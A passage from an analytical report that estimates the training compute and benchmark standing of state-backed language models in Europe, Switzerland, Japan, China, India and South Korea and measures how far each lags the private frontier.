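Prelude and BLOOM took similar amounts of compute, but BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter and Prelude on about 1,100. The Chinchilla study recommended 20, which for Prelude's compute would mean a model with about 67 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens.

OpenEuroLLM almost certainly departed from Chinchilla's recommendation deliberately, since developers now often train small models for much longer than it advises. A model trained this way is somewhat less capable than the best one the same training compute could produce, but it takes much less compute to run. Prelude's parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, so it fits on a single good GPU, whereas BLOOM needed several large ones.

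OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude "broadly competitive" in English with other fully open models of similar scale. On multilingual benchmarks, OpenEuroLLM says Prelude is consistently among the strongest open models it tested.

According to KIberblick's reading of OpenEuroLLM's charts, Prelude's average in German was higher than those of Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B, a newer EuroLLM 9B and Llama 3.1-8B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B was noticeably better than Prelude in German but about level with it in the multilingual comparison. OpenEuroLLM ran these tests on its own model and warns that it didn't specifically check the German ones for overlap with the training text.

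If these results are confirmed, Prelude is a good small base model, and matching Qwen across languages would be an achievement for a public project. It can't hold a conversation or follow instructions yet, but OpenEuroLLM has promised a post-trained version within weeks. To be near-frontier, that version would have to match Gemini 3 Pro, the best model available a year earlier, and none of the published comparisons suggests that it could come close.

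### How far the next run could go

OpenEuroLLM has already started on a larger model. In early December 2026, OpenEuroLLM said that a dense model with 32 billion parameters was "in its opening bars", so training had apparently only just begun. ("Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token.)

The consortium has more computing time than Prelude required. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had received its first 1.5 million GPU-hours, on LUMI, for experiments. In December 2025, it reported a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours, spread over LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and Jupiter, Europe's newest and fastest public machine.

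If all 10 million hours were on A100s running at BigScience's efficiency, they would yield about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than it took to train Falcon-180B in 2023. If they were all on Jupiter's newer chips, the total might be twice that, still only about 11 percent of the estimate for GPT-5. The final run will get less than the total because the grant also has to cover experiments and other models.

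Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, as many as Prelude used, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, three and a half times Prelude's compute and half of Falcon-180B's. It would be the largest run yet on an EU machine and about 3 percent of GPT-5's estimated compute. If its post-training is good, the model could plausibly compete with OLMo 3.1 or Qwen 3, which would be a large improvement on EuroLLM-22B. But OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3 are already about a year or more old, and they were well behind the frontier when they came out.

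EuroLLM's developers also have a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, but they plan to use it to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM*.

In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published three months after the 10-million-hour grant, project leader Jan Hajič also named securing more compute for the final models as a significant challenge.

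## How close did Switzerland's Apertus come?

No training run on the EU's shared machines has used much more compute than BLOOM. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, used about sixteen times as much as BLOOM to train a single model. In early September 2025, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, a fully open model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The initiative is a joint project of two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, which runs the Alps supercomputer.

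### A run the size of Llama's

The team trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger one, the six-times rule gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The technical report, *Apertus*, gives a slightly higher figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The team counted each kind of operation separately, including those that compare tokens with one another, which the six-times rule leaves out.

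| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Apertus-70B's compute in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 16 times as much |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times as much |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 times as much |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | The same |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 30 percent |
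| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 percent |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 percent, or 1/73 |

The last three rows depend on Epoch AI's estimates. Its 90 percent range for GPT-4 puts Apertus at 14 to 77 percent of that model's compute. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three even in its better estimates. If its Grok 3 estimate is off by that much, Apertus could have used as much as 1/24 or as little as 1/220 of Grok 3's compute.

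The run took about 6 million GPU-hours. The chips did roughly 30 percent of the arithmetic they could in theory have done, close to BigScience's 32 percent. The team thinks it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including time lost to failures. At the same efficiency, the 100,000 chips in xAI's cluster would need about four days.

But Apertus had enough compute for a much better model than the frontier ratios suggest. DeepSeek-V3 came out nine months before Apertus and used only about half as much compute. It was still near-frontier at its release, because it outscored GPT-4, which had been the best model a year earlier.

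Llama 3.1-70B is an even more useful comparison because it has the same number of parameters as Apertus-70B and Meta trained it on about the same number of tokens. Any difference in quality must therefore come from something other than the amount of compute.

The Swiss team had reason to expect an advantage. It had changed several parts of the standard design, including the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters in response to its errors. In a trial, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the new recipe predicted text as well as a Llama-style model after 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens. The team also repeated the start of OLMo 2's training with its own recipe, using the same text in the same order. It needed 46 percent fewer tokens to match the 1-billion-parameter OLMo and 30 percent fewer to match the 7-billion-parameter version.

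### The base models

These are the base models' scores, in percent:

| Test | Apertus-70B | Llama 3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | OLMo 2-32B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding (average of six tests) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 62.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| Global-MMLU (MMLU in 15 languages) | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 57.4 | 46.6 |
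| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 57.0 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 43.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

The first row, from the *Apertus* model card, supports the team's claim that its model is comparable to ones "trained behind closed doors". However, the models' scores on those six tests barely differ. Even the small Apertus-8B averaged 65.8, less than two points below the large Apertus model.

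Apertus-70B scored about 11 points below Llama and 18 below Qwen on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. It also scored below both on questions about Switzerland that the Apertus team had written.

The smaller Apertus came much closer to its Meta counterpart, scoring 61.6 percent on MMLU to 63.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Meta's score by more than 12 points but the Swiss team's by fewer than four. Both Apertus models were trained on largely the same text, so the text alone is unlikely to explain why only the larger one fell so far behind.

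A more likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it in a final "cooldown" phase, and scores tend to jump when they do. Apertus-8B showed this jump, but Apertus-70B improved hardly any faster than before. The team suspected that it had set the larger model's peak rate too low. The schedule had been too tight to test other values at full scale.

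Later trials support this explanation. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that when they resumed training the 70B model, they got better results with twice the original peak learning rate. They concluded that the original rate was probably too low.

Apertus was weaker still at mathematics, code and reasoning. Xu and colleagues tested the original base models on eight benchmarks in these areas. Apertus-70B averaged 42.6 percent, while Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta trained with about a ninth as much compute, averaged 45.5. Base models can lose points on such tests just for formatting their answers badly, so the exact difference means little, but a 70-billion-parameter model should have been well ahead.

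### The finished assistant

The team also tested its post-trained version, Apertus-70B-Instruct. The Meta model in this comparison is Llama 3.3-70B, a December 2024 update of Llama 3.1-70B with better post-training, and the EuroLLM-22B version is an early preview.

| Test | Apertus-70B | Llama 3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | OLMo 2-32B | EuroLLM-22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 65.3 |
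| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 | 38.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 64.2 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 64.1 | 56.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 29.0 |

Apertus was about 18 points behind Llama on general knowledge and almost 30 points behind on competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. Its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, was only a little better than guessing.

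*Apertus* calls the model "the leading fully open LLM today", but the team's own results support this only for some uses. OLMo 2-32B has less than half as many parameters as Apertus and was trained with about a fifth of the compute, yet it beat Apertus on five of the seven tests above and practically tied on a sixth. EuroLLM-22B used less than a tenth of the compute and was better at competition maths. Apertus had the highest average score of the fully open models on the team's tests of cultural knowledge, and it translated the Swiss language Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did.

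There is little independent evidence to compare with these scores. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* lists the model but gives it no score on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, because no public service offers access to it. Comparisons with models released the same month therefore rely on individual benchmarks. A hands-on review, heise online's *Apertus tested*, took the technical report as a sign that Apertus couldn't compete with the best models of the time.

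### What reasoning training would have added

Apertus came out about a year after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but it had no reasoning mode. The team had fine-tuned it on example answers and then on preferences between answers, but had not yet used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which had helped many rival models with maths and code. In this method, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

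The technical report names this omission as a reason for the weak maths and coding scores. Xu and colleagues later added the missing stage to an updated version of the model, Apertus 1.5, and tested the model after each step, so it is possible to estimate how much difference it made. These are the 70B model's scores on MATH:

| Stage | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Original Apertus, finished assistant | 27.8 |
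| Apertus 1.5 after more pretraining and new fine-tuning | 38.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.8 |
| After preference training | 52.8 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for about 8 of the 25 points gained. The original Apertus was 32 points behind Llama 3.3 in the same round of tests, so a similar reinforcement learning stage in 2025 might have closed about a quarter of that gap. Llama 3.3 isn't a reasoning model either, which also suggests that much of the gap had other causes.

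More reinforcement learning might have raised scores further. The 70B model had only 180 steps, and the 8B model's scores were still rising when its 480 steps ended.

The omission mattered more in comparison with GPT-5, which gets much of its ability from reasoning training. But Apertus only had to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet to count as near-frontier. It could in principle have done that without a reasoning mode, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't reason at length before answering.

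### How many months behind?

Apertus has no ECI score, but OpenAI published scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four of the tests used to evaluate Apertus. Ranges for Apertus cover the team's tests from 2025 and 2026, which used somewhat different settings.

| Test | Apertus-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 80–85 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, first attempt) | 47 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
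| GSM8K | 75–78 | 57.1 | 92.0 |

The 2025 report's HumanEval score of 73 percent is higher than GPT-4's but not directly comparable, because the report counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, while OpenAI counted only the first. The 47 percent comes from the later tests by Xu and colleagues, who also allowed one attempt.

Apertus was about level with GPT-3.5 on three tests and clearly ahead on the fourth, but behind GPT-4 on all four. The first GPT-3.5 model came out about 42 months before Apertus, and GPT-4 about 30 months before, so the lag was between about 30 and 42 months, probably closer to 42.

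OpenAI's figures may, however, describe a later version of GPT-3.5. The March 2022 version solved only 35 percent of GSM8K in Stanford's tests. If OpenAI's 57 percent is for the November 2022 version, matching GPT-3.5 would put Apertus about 33 months behind.

Apertus was not near-frontier. It scored 47 percent on HumanEval and about 30 percent on MATH, while Anthropic had reported 92 and 71 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apertus would have fallen short even under a rule that allowed a twenty-four-month lag, because it would still have had to match GPT-4.

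Apertus had sixteen times BLOOM's compute but probably lagged the frontier by longer than BLOOM, which was a little over two years behind on English accuracy. The frontier had advanced a long way since 2022, and Apertus had not made full use of its compute.

### Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026), is not a newly pretrained model. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, project co-leader Martin Jaggi says it builds on the first release "rather than introducing an entirely new model".

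The team resumed training from the original models, adding about 4 trillion tokens for the 8B version and 2 trillion for the 70B. For the larger model, that comes to:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

This is 13 percent of the original run but more than twice what BigScience used for all of BLOOM. The team had planned to train the 70B model on twice as many tokens but stopped early to free the machine for the next Apertus.

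A little over half of the added tokens were ordinary text. The rest were images, audio and their descriptions, which taught the model to understand pictures and speech, though it still answers only in text. The team also quadrupled the maximum input length, to 262,144 tokens, and added an optional thinking mode. Some of the reasoning examples for fine-tuning came from companies' open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

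In the last main phase of pretraining, the team raised the share of maths and code from 15 to 41 percent of the text. The 70B base model's score rose from 54 to 71 percent on GSM8K and from 56 to 85 percent on HumanEval. The higher learning rate may have contributed too.

The finished 70B assistant also improved on almost every test that Xu and colleagues report. One exception was XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which its score fell from 47.1 to 42.3 percent. This table shows some of the other results, with thinking turned off for all models:

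| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 75.1 | 85.0 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

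Apertus 1.5 improved most in maths, programming and following instructions. Instruction following had been a clear weak spot of the first version, according to *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, a review by the Swiss digital agency Liip. The 8B version of Apertus 1.5 scored 87.1 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 84.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

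But the 70B model was still behind Llama 3.3 on every test in the table, 19 months after Meta released it. The gap is still wide on GPQA, and newer open-weight models with fewer than half as many parameters did even better than Llama 3.3.

Thinking mode helped with maths but didn't make Apertus competitive with good reasoning models. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for school students, it raised the 70B model's score from 15 to 28 percent. Two other fully open models, OLMo 3.1-32B and Abu Dhabi's K2 Think V2, scored 80 and 85 percent. Apertus 1.5's score falls between those OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o (about 9 percent) and o1-preview (45 percent), which puts it 22 to 26 months behind the frontier on this test.

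Apertus's lag in general knowledge was longer. On MMLU and GSM8K, Apertus 1.5 scores between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on HumanEval it scores slightly above GPT-4, which was 40 months old by July 2026. In the ten and a half months between its two releases, Apertus made most of the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had taken OpenAI a year. By that measure, its lag in months stayed roughly the same.

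The capability gap probably grew. GPT-4 is about 8 points above GPT-3.5 on the ECI, while the best available model went from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 between Apertus's two releases, a gain of 12.5 points.

To be near-frontier in July 2026, a model had to at least match OpenAI's o1, then 19 months old. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 percent on the 2024 AIME, more than two and a half times Apertus 1.5's score with thinking on.

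Apertus 2.0 will be the next test of what Alps can do. The project's roadmap schedules it for 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

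## How close have state-backed efforts in Japan, China, South Korea and India come?

Asian governments have supported language models in more varied ways than Switzerland, which gave one project a large share of one public machine. Japan has used public supercomputers and commercial clouds, sometimes for the same project. In 2021, Chinese state laboratories provided machines for some of the largest models in the world. South Korea and India now mostly pay for GPUs that companies use.

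This table lists the main models. Most operation counts come from the six-times rule, and the last column gives the best private model of the time with its ECI score.

| Model | Hardware | Operations | Released | Best private model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Pengcheng Laboratory, China | About 5 × 10²² | April 2021 | GPT-3 (no score) |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory | Perhaps 1 × 10²⁴ | December 2021 | No score |
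| Fugaku-LLM | Fugaku, Japan | 3.0 × 10²² | May 2024 | GPT-4o (128.8) |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Google Cloud, then SAKURA Internet | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | December 2024 | o1 (142.7) |
| K-EXAONE | Government-rented GPUs, South Korea | About 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Around New Year 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) |
| Sarvam 105B | Subsidised GPUs, India | About 7 × 10²³ | Early 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | ABCI 3.0, Japan | 2.7 × 10²³ | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) |
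| LLM-jp-4 33B | Probably ABCI 3.0 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |

### Fugaku, a supercomputer without GPUs

Fugaku, at the research institute RIKEN in Kobe, led the Top500 list from 2020 to 2022. But it runs on CPUs, general-purpose processors that Fujitsu designed with scientific simulation in mind. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes how a team from universities, RIKEN and several companies trained a language model on it, partly because GPUs were scarce. The team adapted standard training software to the machine, made matrix multiplication six times as fast and tripled the speed of communication between processors.

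Fugaku-LLM came out on 13 May 2024, the same day as GPT-4o. It had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them Japanese. That comes to 3.0 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 four years earlier.

Fugaku-LLM scored 5.5 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which a strong language model grades answers in a conversation. This was the best result for an open model that Japanese developers had trained on their own data, but few such models existed because most Japanese companies were adapting foreign ones.

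The run used only 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. In the same time, the whole machine would have performed about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly enough to train GPT-3. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggested that all of Fugaku could train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. That estimate is too optimistic because it multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by 11.5, which raises the compute about 130-fold while the hardware grows only 11.5-fold. Such a run would take more than eleven times as long as the original.

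### LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model

Japan's largest open effort is LLM-jp, a research community that the National Institute of Informatics (NII) organizes. It trained its first 13-billion-parameter model on mdx, a platform that universities share, and then tried out a 175-billion-parameter model on ABCI, a public AI supercomputer.

Training moved to commercial clouds for the full-size model, LLM-jp-3 172B. According to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, the industry ministry's GENIAC programme supported the first 0.4 trillion tokens of training, on Google Cloud. An education ministry grant then paid the Japanese company SAKURA Internet for the rest, up to 2.1 trillion tokens. Like Falcon, the model was state-funded and trained on rented hardware.

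Training the model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 172 billion parameters × 2.1 trillion tokens). That is more than five times BLOOM's compute, but about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4, which was already 21 months old.

The change of cloud was not planned to suit the model. NEDO, the government agency that runs GENIAC with the ministry, reported that the team had finished only about a sixth of the pretraining when the programme's support ended in August 2024. At that point the developers expected the finished model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and come close to GPT-4.

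The model narrowly beat GPT-3.5, scoring 0.613 to 0.590 on a collection of 26 Japanese datasets and 0.669 to 0.653 on GENIAC's own set of tests. If the comparison was with the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022, the lag was 33 months. If it was with a much later version, GPT-4 may have been the first model to reach that level, which would reduce the lag to 21 months. The tests were also mostly of Japanese, the language the model was built for. To be near-frontier in December 2024, it would have had to match GPT-4.

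LLM-jp also lost a lot of compute to a mistake. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* describes two earlier versions, trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens, that performed badly because of problems with the training settings. The cause may have been a small constant in the optimizer, since NEDO's list of the project's results includes the discovery that this constant has a large effect. If the second version was a continuation of the first, the failed run took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the failed and successful runs together took nearly as much compute as Falcon-180B.

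Still, compute doesn't account for most of the gap with the best open models. DeepSeek-V3 came out two days after LLM-jp's model and was close to the frontier, though it used only about one and a half times as much compute.

### LLM-jp-4, back on a public machine

The next generation is better evidence about public supercomputers. According to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"*, NII trained the first two LLM-jp-4 models from scratch on ABCI 3.0, which the state research institute AIST operates. One is a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 32 billion parameters per token.

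A dense 33-billion-parameter version followed, probably on the same machine. LLM-jp gives its exact size and reports training on 11.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 33.2 billion × 11.7 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about four times as much as any completed EU run and a little over a third of Apertus-70B's total. ABCI 3.0 could do more, since it has about 6,100 Nvidia H200 GPUs. At 40 percent efficiency, the whole machine could train this model in about 11 days. Training GPT-5 would take it ten months, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

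NII announced that the first two models had surpassed GPT-4o on several benchmarks. This table shows scores on the conversation tests, which GPT-5.4 graded. Scores in the first two rows are out of 10, and the rest are out of 5. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning setting, and the LLM-jp models and gpt-oss-20b ran at medium.

| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | LLM-jp-4 33B | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
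|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Japanese | 7.82 | 8.00 | 7.33 | 7.29 | 8.98 |
| MT-Bench, English | 7.86 | 8.24 | 7.85 | 7.69 | 8.85 |
| AnswerCarefully (safety, Japanese) | 3.70 | 3.79 | 3.55 | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| llm-jp-instructions (hand-written Japanese questions) | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.16 | 4.07 | 4.83 |

The announcement is accurate about MT-Bench, but GPT-4o scored higher on both other tests. The GPT-4o version in the table was also 20 months old when the first LLM-jp-4 models came out, and it answered without reasoning first.

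MT-Bench is a weak measure of general ability. NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4* reported that the previous generation's best model beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4, apparently on the same kind of test. But Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) later reported in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* that this model scored only 31 percent on a Japanese version of GPQA, not much better than guessing.

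LLM-jp-4 improved much more on such tests. The 32B-A3B model scored 54 percent on the Japanese GPQA and 52 percent on the English one, and it solved 40 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. Apertus 1.5 scored much lower on both GPQA and AIME despite using more than twenty times the training compute, though its GPQA score was measured without its thinking mode.

But LLM-jp-4 was still behind open-weight models of similar size from private companies. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of many tests in each language. In Japanese, the 32B-A3B model averaged 0.605, level with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In English, it averaged 0.650, compared with 0.714 for Qwen3-8B and 0.704 for gpt-oss-20b.

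Third Intelligence, an outside developer, reports similar results in *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*, a page about its fine-tuned version of LLM-jp-4. The original LLM-jp-4 beats Qwen3-30B on the Japanese MT-Bench. But it scores 70 percent to Qwen's 80 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and 68 to Qwen's 75 on the Japanese version of MMLU-Pro. The two models have almost the same design and size, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about three times as many tokens.

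Much of the reasoning ability also comes from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. LLM-jp had it write reasoning steps and answers for more than a million prompts, then fine-tuned its own models on the best of them. It used no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as training the largest LLM-jp-4 model.

Comparisons with two earlier models suggest that the 32B-A3B model was 19 to 23 months behind the frontier. GPT-4o had scored about 54 percent on GPQA in May 2024, and o1-preview had solved 45 percent of the AIME problems that September. The lag is shorter than Apertus's but too long to count as near-frontier. By April 2026, a near-frontier model had to match Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6 on the ECI. Even gpt-oss-20b, which beat LLM-jp-4 on most of the harder tests, scores 136.8.

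### What Japan plans next

NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) describes a September update that improved only the post-training, and NII plans to add reinforcement learning in version 4.2. NII also plans a mixture-of-experts model with 332 billion parameters, due by March 2027. It will have about ten times as many parameters as the 33-billion-parameter model but use only about 31 billion of them per token. Unless NII trains it on more text than the smaller model, the run will take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the smaller model took.

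Japan's largest commitment is now to a company, Noetra. Its core investors are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and it plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The cluster would have more than four times as many GPUs as ABCI 3.0, each two generations newer. Engineers on loan from AIST will work on the model. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has promised 387.3 billion yen for a domestic model to control robots. This is probably Noetra's project. But the cluster won't start operating until June 2028, so Noetra will have to begin on other Japanese providers' hardware.

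The state communications institute NICT has used ABCI 3.0 to train a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters from scratch, according to NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*. The institute prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text for the model. If a token covers about five bytes and the model is dense, one pass through that text would take about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, more than any LLM-jp model took. But the model's size is weak evidence of its ability, as several Chinese projects had shown in 2021.

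### China's giants of 2021

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters became a target for Chinese laboratories, and within 18 months several had passed it.

Huawei and its academic partners announced PanGu-α in April 2021. They trained the largest version, which had 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. But it trained on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, so the run used less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

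PanGu-α was trained on about one token for every five parameters. The same compute would have suited a model with about 20 billion parameters at the ratio the Chinchilla study later recommended. The developers seem to have published benchmark scores mainly for versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. They seem to have published only sample outputs and a measure of how well it predicted text for the largest version. There was little evidence that the largest version matched GPT-3, even in Chinese.

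ERNIE 3.0 Titan came closer to the private frontier in compute than any other model trained even partly on a state laboratory's hardware. Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory released the results in December 2021, after training a dense model with 260 billion parameters on a mixture of Nvidia and Ascend chips. Epoch AI's database puts the compute at about 10²⁴ operations. If that is right, the model took three times as much compute as GPT-3 and slightly more than Microsoft and Nvidia had used for TNLG v2 two months earlier.

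ERNIE 3.0 Titan's developers reported record results on dozens of Chinese datasets, but mainly against other Chinese models. Zeng and colleagues provided a better check in 2022 with GLM-130B, which had half as many parameters and took about a third of the compute. They reported that it beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24 percent on seven Chinese tests and by 13 percent on five others. They had an interest in their own model winning, but GLM-130B ranked only eighth in Stanford's English tests, so ERNIE 3.0 Titan was probably not at the frontier in capability.

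Wu Dao 2.0 had the most impressive parameter count, at 1.75 trillion, ten times that of GPT-3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit with government funding, announced it in June 2021. It was a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its compute. The academy claimed leading results on nine language and image benchmarks, but outsiders couldn't test the full model, so they had no good way to check whether it was better than GPT-3.

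The BaGuaLu training system reached a still larger scale, using all of the new Sunway supercomputer, an exascale machine with more than 37 million processor cores. In a 2022 paper, its developers reported training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations a second, and said the system could handle 174 trillion parameters. They measured training speed but did not train a model to completion and test what it could do.

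At that rate, the Sunway machine could have performed all of GPT-3's training operations in under four days and GPT-4's in about eight months. In principle, China therefore had a public machine with enough computing power to train a frontier model in 2021. Nobody seems to have used it for that. Doing so would have meant taking the machine away from its other users for months, and would also have required enough good text and a tested training method.

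The record is more solid for InternLM-20B, a smaller model that China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released in September 2023, the same month as Falcon-180B. Epoch AI gives both models an ECI score of 111.7, so the laboratory evidently matched Abu Dhabi's result with about a fourteenth of the compute. InternLM-20B was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.8 × 10²³ operations. It isn't clear who owned the hardware.

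Since then, companies have made most of China's progress. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the strongest Chinese models in its data come from firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its 2025 flagship, Intern-S1, on Alibaba's Qwen3.

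### India's subsidised GPUs

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. The mission arranged access to more than 38,000 GPUs at commercial providers and pays part of the rent. In April 2025 it chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build the first national model and promised the company 4,096 H100s for about six months.

The grant was large by the standards of public computing. Running continuously at 40 percent efficiency, that many chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active, and was trained on roughly 12 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or about 3 percent of that capacity.

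Sarvam released the 105-billion-parameter model in early 2026, along with a smaller one. It trained both from scratch, whereas it had made Sarvam-M in 2025 by adapting a Mistral model. In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model performed about as well as good open-weight models of similar size, such as gpt-oss-120b. It seems to have done less well on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scoring about 18 when the leading models scored around 50. Sarvam designed the models to work well in Indian languages, which that index barely measures.

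BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is closer to a public research project. Its first text model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters, and in February 2026 the consortium presented a 17-billion-parameter successor for 22 Indian languages. Neither model was an attempt to reach the frontier. The government has since backed a plan for models with up to a trillion parameters. The compute required will depend on how many of those parameters are active and how much training text the consortium can find.

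### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models and set them the goal of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of recent leading models from abroad. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The ministry rented GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to teams that needed them. Regular reviews would eliminate the weakest teams.

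The rules also required original models. At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver. The reviewers thought Naver had violated that requirement by using a pretrained image component from Alibaba's Qwen.

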